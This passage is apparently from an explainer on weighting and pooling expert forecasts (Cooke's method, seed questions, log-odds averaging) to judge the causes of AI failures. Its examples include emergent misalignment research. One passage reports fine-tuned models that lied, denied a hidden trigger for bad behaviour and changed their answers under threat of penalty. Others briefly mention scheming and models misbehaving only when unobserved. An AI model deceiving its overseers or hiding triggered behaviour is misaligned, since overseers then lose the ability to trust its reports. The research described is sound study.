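The third expert gave the narrowest ranges, but the true value fell outside six of the ten. Even without a cut-off, this expert's weight would be below 1%, because statistical accuracy can differ between experts by factors of thousands, while informativeness usually differs much less. Experts therefore can't gain influence just by giving narrow ranges.

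Cooke includes a cut-off so that experts get the best long-run score only by stating what they really believe. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the weighted panel the best combined score. The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' whole probability distributions.

### Whether the weights help

Most experts do badly on these tests. In 49 studies since 2006, on subjects from volcanoes to invasive carp, only 140 of 530 experts had a statistical accuracy of at least 0.05, which a perfectly calibrated expert would reach about 95% of the time. But most of the studies had at least one or two experts who passed. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. Organisers who recruit by counting publications, as they did for much of the EPA panel on air pollution, may therefore miss the experts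 who forecast well.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared ways of combining the same experts' answers. The simplest averaged the experts' medians. Averaging their full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved predictions by 46%, and doing the same with performance weights improved them by 65%. If these figures are reductions in error, an error of 100 under the simplest method fell to 54 with equal weights and 35 with performance weights. Most of the gain came from using the experts' full distributions, which requires no seed questions.

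This evidence comes from the method's inventor and his colleagues. Analysts can check predictions only on the seed questions, because only those have known answers. Using the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result favours the weighted panel. A fairer check is to set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

Weighting could also favor experts who were only lucky. In an earlier version of the analysis, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) tested the hypothesis that differences between experts on a panel are due only to chance. Rejecting it for all 49 panels would be wrong for about ten of them, so on most panels some experts were probably better than others.

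Ten questions are still few for judging one expert. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time has a 17% chance of missing no more than twice in ten questions and looking reasonably well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated expert has a 7% chance of missing three or more times and looking overconfident.

Cooke designed his method for quantities, but a hypothesis about a cause is true or false. Organisers can instead ask experts to estimate the size of an effect, such as how many of 200 failures a change in training would have prevented. If they need yes-or-no questions, they can use the Brier score, but they should ask more questions, because a single yes-or-no outcome is weak evidence about whether 0.6 was a better answer than 0.7.

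### Seed questions about AI failures

A good seed question requires the same kind of judgement as the real one. Unpublished experiments are better sources than published results such as CoinRun's, which would mostly test memory. Experts can't look up the answers, so they have to think about what training does to a system. For example, organisers could train CoinRun agents with the coin displaced in 0.5% of levels, a share that Langosco and colleagues did not try, and ask experts how often the agents will run past the coin.

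Experts could also be tested on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on insecure code made a model misbehave broadly. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered it, told Daniel Filan (2025) that his team had done few experiments mixing insecure code with other training data. Experts could predict how often a model trained on such a mixture would give harmful answers.

The questions would have to be very specific. In the original experiment, the model gave harmful answers 6% of the time on questions the researchers had registered in advance, and 20% of the time on questions they selected because the effect was strongest there. Evans recalled that the rate on the selected questions rose to something like 60% with a newer model, GPT-4.1. A prediction of 15% would be too high for the first set of questions and too low for the second. Results also vary when researchers repeat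 the same training, so experts should predict an average over several training runs.

Organisers also need to avoid choosing experiments because their results were surprising. Even a calibrated expert's 90% ranges miss one result in ten, and a test made up of surprising results could contain so many of these misses that any panel would look incompetent. An AI company could instead draw seed questions at random from all its unpublished experiments, including those that found no effect.

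### The survey before emergent misalignment

Evans and his colleagues did something close to this with a single result. Before releasing their paper on emergent misalignment, they surveyed AI researchers and safety researchers without revealing that they had found anything surprising. Evans told Filan that people "really did not predict this kind of thing". In 2026 he told Zershaaneh Qureshi that respondents to this "little survey" had not expected the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up project, also says the responses showed that the effect was highly unexpected.

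Evans described the survey to Filan and Qureshi without giving the number of respondents, the wording of the questions or anyone's probabilities. Without these, nobody can use the survey to judge the respondents' calibration. For example, a respondent who gave the result a probability of 0.20 and one who gave it 0.001 would both have found it unexpected, but the first would have given it 200 times the probability. Even a full set of answers would cover only one result, which the team had good reason to ask about because it was so strange.

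The survey is better evidence about the state of the theory. Evans knows of no theory or argument that predicted the effect. His team found it by accident while studying whether models could describe their own behaviour. A model trained to write insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned, so one of the team, Jan Betley, asked it unrelated questions to check whether it was.

Evans now thinks that training changed the character of the assistant the model plays. Given everything the model has read, an assistant that is malicious in general may be more probable than one that is malicious only when writing Python. He doesn't claim this is a full explanation.

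Before the experiment, however, someone could have used the same idea to predict a different result. Most insecure code presumably comes from careless programmers, so a model that takes on a likely character might have become sloppy rather than evil. Supporters can avoid fitting the explanation to a known result by using it to predict which other kinds of training will have the same effect.

### Guessing the experiments but not the results

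Language models can also take tests of this kind. The online post *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* reports a test of seven models on four AI safety papers from 2026. The researchers hid every experiment except the main one in each paper and gave the models up to 64 guesses at the hidden ones. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each guess matched a hidden experiment.

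| Paper | Hidden experiments | Found by the best single model, on average | Found by all the models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec Midtraining | 8 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Prefill Awareness | 12 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Alignment Pretraining | 9 | 5.2 | 7 |
| Conditional Misalignment | 7 | 2.0 | 2 |

Results varied more between papers than between models. Five of the seven hidden experiments in the hardest paper were about inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. Models that didn't propose this technique missed most of the paper's hidden experiments. The test used only four papers, and each model made four attempts at each paper, so the results may not apply to safety research in general.

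A guess counted as correct if it named the right experiment, even if it predicted the opposite result. The test therefore measured whether models could think of what to check, which is useful for listing rival explanations, but not whether they were calibrated. Researchers could easily extend it by asking the models for the probability of each possible result.

They would need to make sure that the models had not already read the papers. The researchers first asked the models whether they recognised each paper. Two said they recognised *Alignment Pretraining*, but a commenter pointed out that one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, was released before the paper. The researchers accepted the correction and then asked the models to name each paper's authors from its title. Using unpublished results avoids the problem.

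### Three years of forecasts from the Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 Persuasion Tournament provides much more data on calibration, though not for questions about causes. Its participants answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

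Both groups underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
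| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The results were far from independent, because faster progress in AI would make all four more likely. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but if the results count as one piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. This is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about the speed of AI progress.

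The superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, compared with the experts' $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts did better on the AI questions, so the group given more weight would have depended on which questions were used to set the weights.

Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

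The institute also checked whether accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament's short-term results therefore give no reason to prefer either the AI specialists' or the superforecasters' estimate of the extinction risk. Forecasting skill may still matter for such risks, because thirty-eight questions measure individual skill only roughly, and many of them concerned unlikely events or slow trends, on which a good forecaster has little chance to stand out. The next group of questions will have answers in 2030.

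### What a good forecasting record says about mechanisms

Individual forecasters could not beat an algorithm that extends a trend without modeling its causes. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that someone understands why AI systems fail. It does show that the person can turn evidence into sensible probabilities, which also matters when judging causes.

An expert's record of predicting experimental results is more relevant, but only if different mechanisms lead to different predictions. A good example is the control experiment in which the requests for insecure code stated a harmless purpose, because the rival explanations led to different predictions. Organisers should choose as many seed questions of this kind as possible.

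People who agree about an experiment's result and its cause may still disagree about what it implies. Filan mentioned that some people who worry about AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, considered emergent misalignment very good news, because if a little bad training makes a model bad in general, a little good training might make it good in general. Evans was warier, because models often generalise in unexpected ways and a model could learn to misbehave only when nobody would notice. An experiment on whether narrow good training generalises could settle this disagreement, but a seed question about harmful answers cannot.

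Experts who are good at judging one system may not be good at judging another, so weights based on their answers to CoinRun questions are suitable only for questions about similar agents. For a language model's failure, organisers should base the weights on questions about experiments with language models, or go back to weighting the experts equally.

### Language models as substitute experts

Language models are cheap and available, so organisers may be tempted to use them in place of a panel. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk asked the 241 models for the most likely primary cause of an AI catastrophe as well as its probability. They had to choose one of four causes:

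| Cause | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI ("rogue AI") | 88% |
| Competitive pressure to deploy unsafe AI | 10% |
| Accidents and failures in organisations | 1% |
| Malicious use | 0% |

These percentages are shares of votes, not probabilities. If every model gave rogue AI a 40% chance of being the cause and the other three causes 20% each, all of them would choose rogue AI, and the table would show 100% for rogue AI. Kauk also told the models in the prompt that the causes can interact, but did not let them divide their answer. To get probabilities, Kauk would have had to ask each model to spread 100% across the four causes.

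"Rogue AI" is also too broad a category for studying mechanisms. The prompt's examples of it included AI systems pushing flawed objectives to extremes, goals drifting as conditions change, and deception. The first resembles reward misspecification and the last resembles scheming, so a model would have chosen "rogue AI" whether it attributed failure to faulty rewards or to scheming.

The models probably drew much of their answers from what people have published. They mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in about 18% of their explanations, and may have relied on such sources in others without mentioning them. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. This lack of independence would also explain why the estimates were so close together.

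How much this overlap reduces the value of a large panel depends on how similar its members' mistakes are. If the errors of n experts all have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models are worth about two. Nobody has measured the correlation for extinction estimates, since nobody knows the right answer, but models that learned from the same text and went through similar training could easily have a higher one.

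Some of Kauk's results are harder to explain as simple repetition. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. The more capable models might estimate the risk more accurately. Their estimates might also reflect more of what worried people have written about AI. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones. Letting models reason for longer widened their ranges but hardly changed their best estimates.

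Models could have access to information about their own workings that human experts lack. Evans and other researchers tested this by training two models to predict how the first would behave, for example whether it would continue a random list of numbers with an odd or an even number. Both saw the same data about the first model, so the first could predict better only by using information the second could not see. It did predict better, but models were very bad at predicting themselves before this training.

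A model may therefore be more useful as a source of evidence about its own failure than as an expert on AI failures in general. The models trained on insecure code could report that they sometimes wrote vulnerable code, and their low ratings of their own alignment led to the discovery of emergent misalignment. But these models also lied more often than others. One of them tended to deny having a hidden trigger for its bad behaviour, and its answers changed when the researchers threatened it with a penalty for lying. An investigator would have to check these reports against other evidence.

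To test whether a language model adds anything, organisers should give it the same unpublished seed questions as the human experts. A model can answer hundreds of them, so organisers can measure its calibration much more precisely than a person's. They should ask each question several times, because in Kauk's study the named cause varied between runs for more than a quarter of the combinations of model and reasoning setting. If the model's predictions improve the panel's accuracy on these questions, organisers should give them some weight on similar questions.

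### Combining the answers

Suppose one expert gives goal misgeneralisation a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.50. The ordinary average, which statisticians call a linear pool, is 0.255. The main alternative is to average the logarithms of the odds. The first expert's odds are 1/99 and the second's are 1. Averaging their logarithms is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root, which gives about 0.10, or a probability of 0.09. For any number of experts with weights wᵢ that sum to one, the two rules are

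$$p_{\text{linear}}=\sum_i w_i\,p_i \qquad\qquad \frac{p_{\text{log}}}{1-p_{\text{log}}}=\prod_i\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}$$

The choice between an ordinary average of the experts' probabilities and an average of their log-odds can change a decision. A retraining experiment that costs $10,000 and would save $100,000 if the hypothesis is true is worth running when the hypothesis has a probability above 0.10. Here, only the ordinary average is high enough to justify the experiment.

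The two rules differ mainly in how they treat extreme answers. Here the second expert stays at 0.50 while the first becomes more sceptical:

| First expert | Ordinary average | Average of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.255 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 0.250 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0 |

Averaging the experts' probabilities gives nearly the same result whether one expert answers "one in a hundred" or "one in ten thousand", although the second is a much stronger claim. Averaging the log-odds preserves the difference, but lets one expert who answers 0 overrule everyone else. Averaging the log-odds is therefore defensible only if the experts have thought carefully about very small probabilities and can justify them.

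The ordinary average is the right choice if the organisers believe that one of the experts has the correct picture but can't tell which. If the two experts are equally likely to be right, the probability is 0.255. The ordinary average also gives consistent answers when experts divide a hypothesis's probability differently among its parts. Suppose the robot may have learned to head for the door or for the nearest wall. One expert gives these proxies probabilities of 0.30 and 0.01, and another gives the reverse, so both think there is a 0.31 chance that the robot learned one or the other. The ordinary average is 0.155 for each proxy, which keeps the total at 0.31. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.06 for each, which lowers the total to 0.12.

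Averaging the log-odds has a different advantage if the organisers plan to update the combined prior, because the result is the same whether they pool the experts' answers before or after updating. Suppose a new finding is 60% likely if the robot misgeneralised and 10% likely if it did not, a likelihood ratio of 6. Updating the pooled odds of 0.10 gives a posterior probability of 0.38, and so does updating each expert first and then averaging the log-odds. With ordinary averages, pooling first gives 0.67, while updating each expert first gives 0.06 and 0.86, which average to 0.46.

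The gap between 0.67 and 0.46 arises because the finding is also evidence about the experts. The first expert's beliefs gave the finding a probability of about 0.11, and the second's gave it 0.35. If one of them is right, it is now more likely to be the second, who should get 77% of the weight instead of half. With those weights, the average is 0.67 again. Organisers who use ordinary averages should therefore either pool before updating or revise the weights when they update.

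An average of experts' probabilities can't be more extreme than the most confident expert's, even when their combined evidence justifies it. Suppose that five engineers each give a particular cause a probability of 0.50, and each then finds a separate, independent piece of evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each engineer's probability rises to 0.80, so the average is also 0.80, but someone who had seen all five pieces of evidence would be at 0.999. If the engineers had all seen the same piece of evidence, 0.80 would be correct. Organisers can only tell whether the evidence was shared if they have recorded what each expert used. When the experts are language models trained on much the same text, it is safer to assume that it was.

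### When to report the fields separately

When a panel spans several fields, the organisers can combine the answers within each field and then decide whether to combine the fields. Suppose robot trainers believe goal misgeneralisation causes between 50% and 70% of the failures, and safety engineers believe it causes between 5% and 15%. Averaging the ends of these ranges gives 27.5% to 42.5%, which neither group considers likely. Averaging the full distributions, as Cooke does, produces a curve with two humps, one for each group. The mean of that curve is about 35%, so a report that gives only the mean hides the disagreement.

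Combining the fields' answers makes sense if they are similar, if relevant seed questions show how much weight each field deserves, or if someone must make a single decision and has explained why the weights are appropriate. Otherwise the organisers should publish a separate distribution for each field. For extinction from AI, the Persuasion Tournament's medians of 3% and 0.38% average to 1.7%, or to 1.1% when averaging the log-odds. The two groups were about equally accurate on the short-term questions, so those results give no basis for choosing the weights, and the two medians are more informative than either average.

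Separate distributions also let readers apply their own weights. If the trainers' median is 0.60 and the safety engineers' is 0.20, a manager who trusts the trainers twice as much gets a weighted average of 0.47, and one who trusts the safety engineers twice as much gets 0.33. If an experiment would be worth running at either figure, the two managers can go ahead without agreeing on whom to trust.
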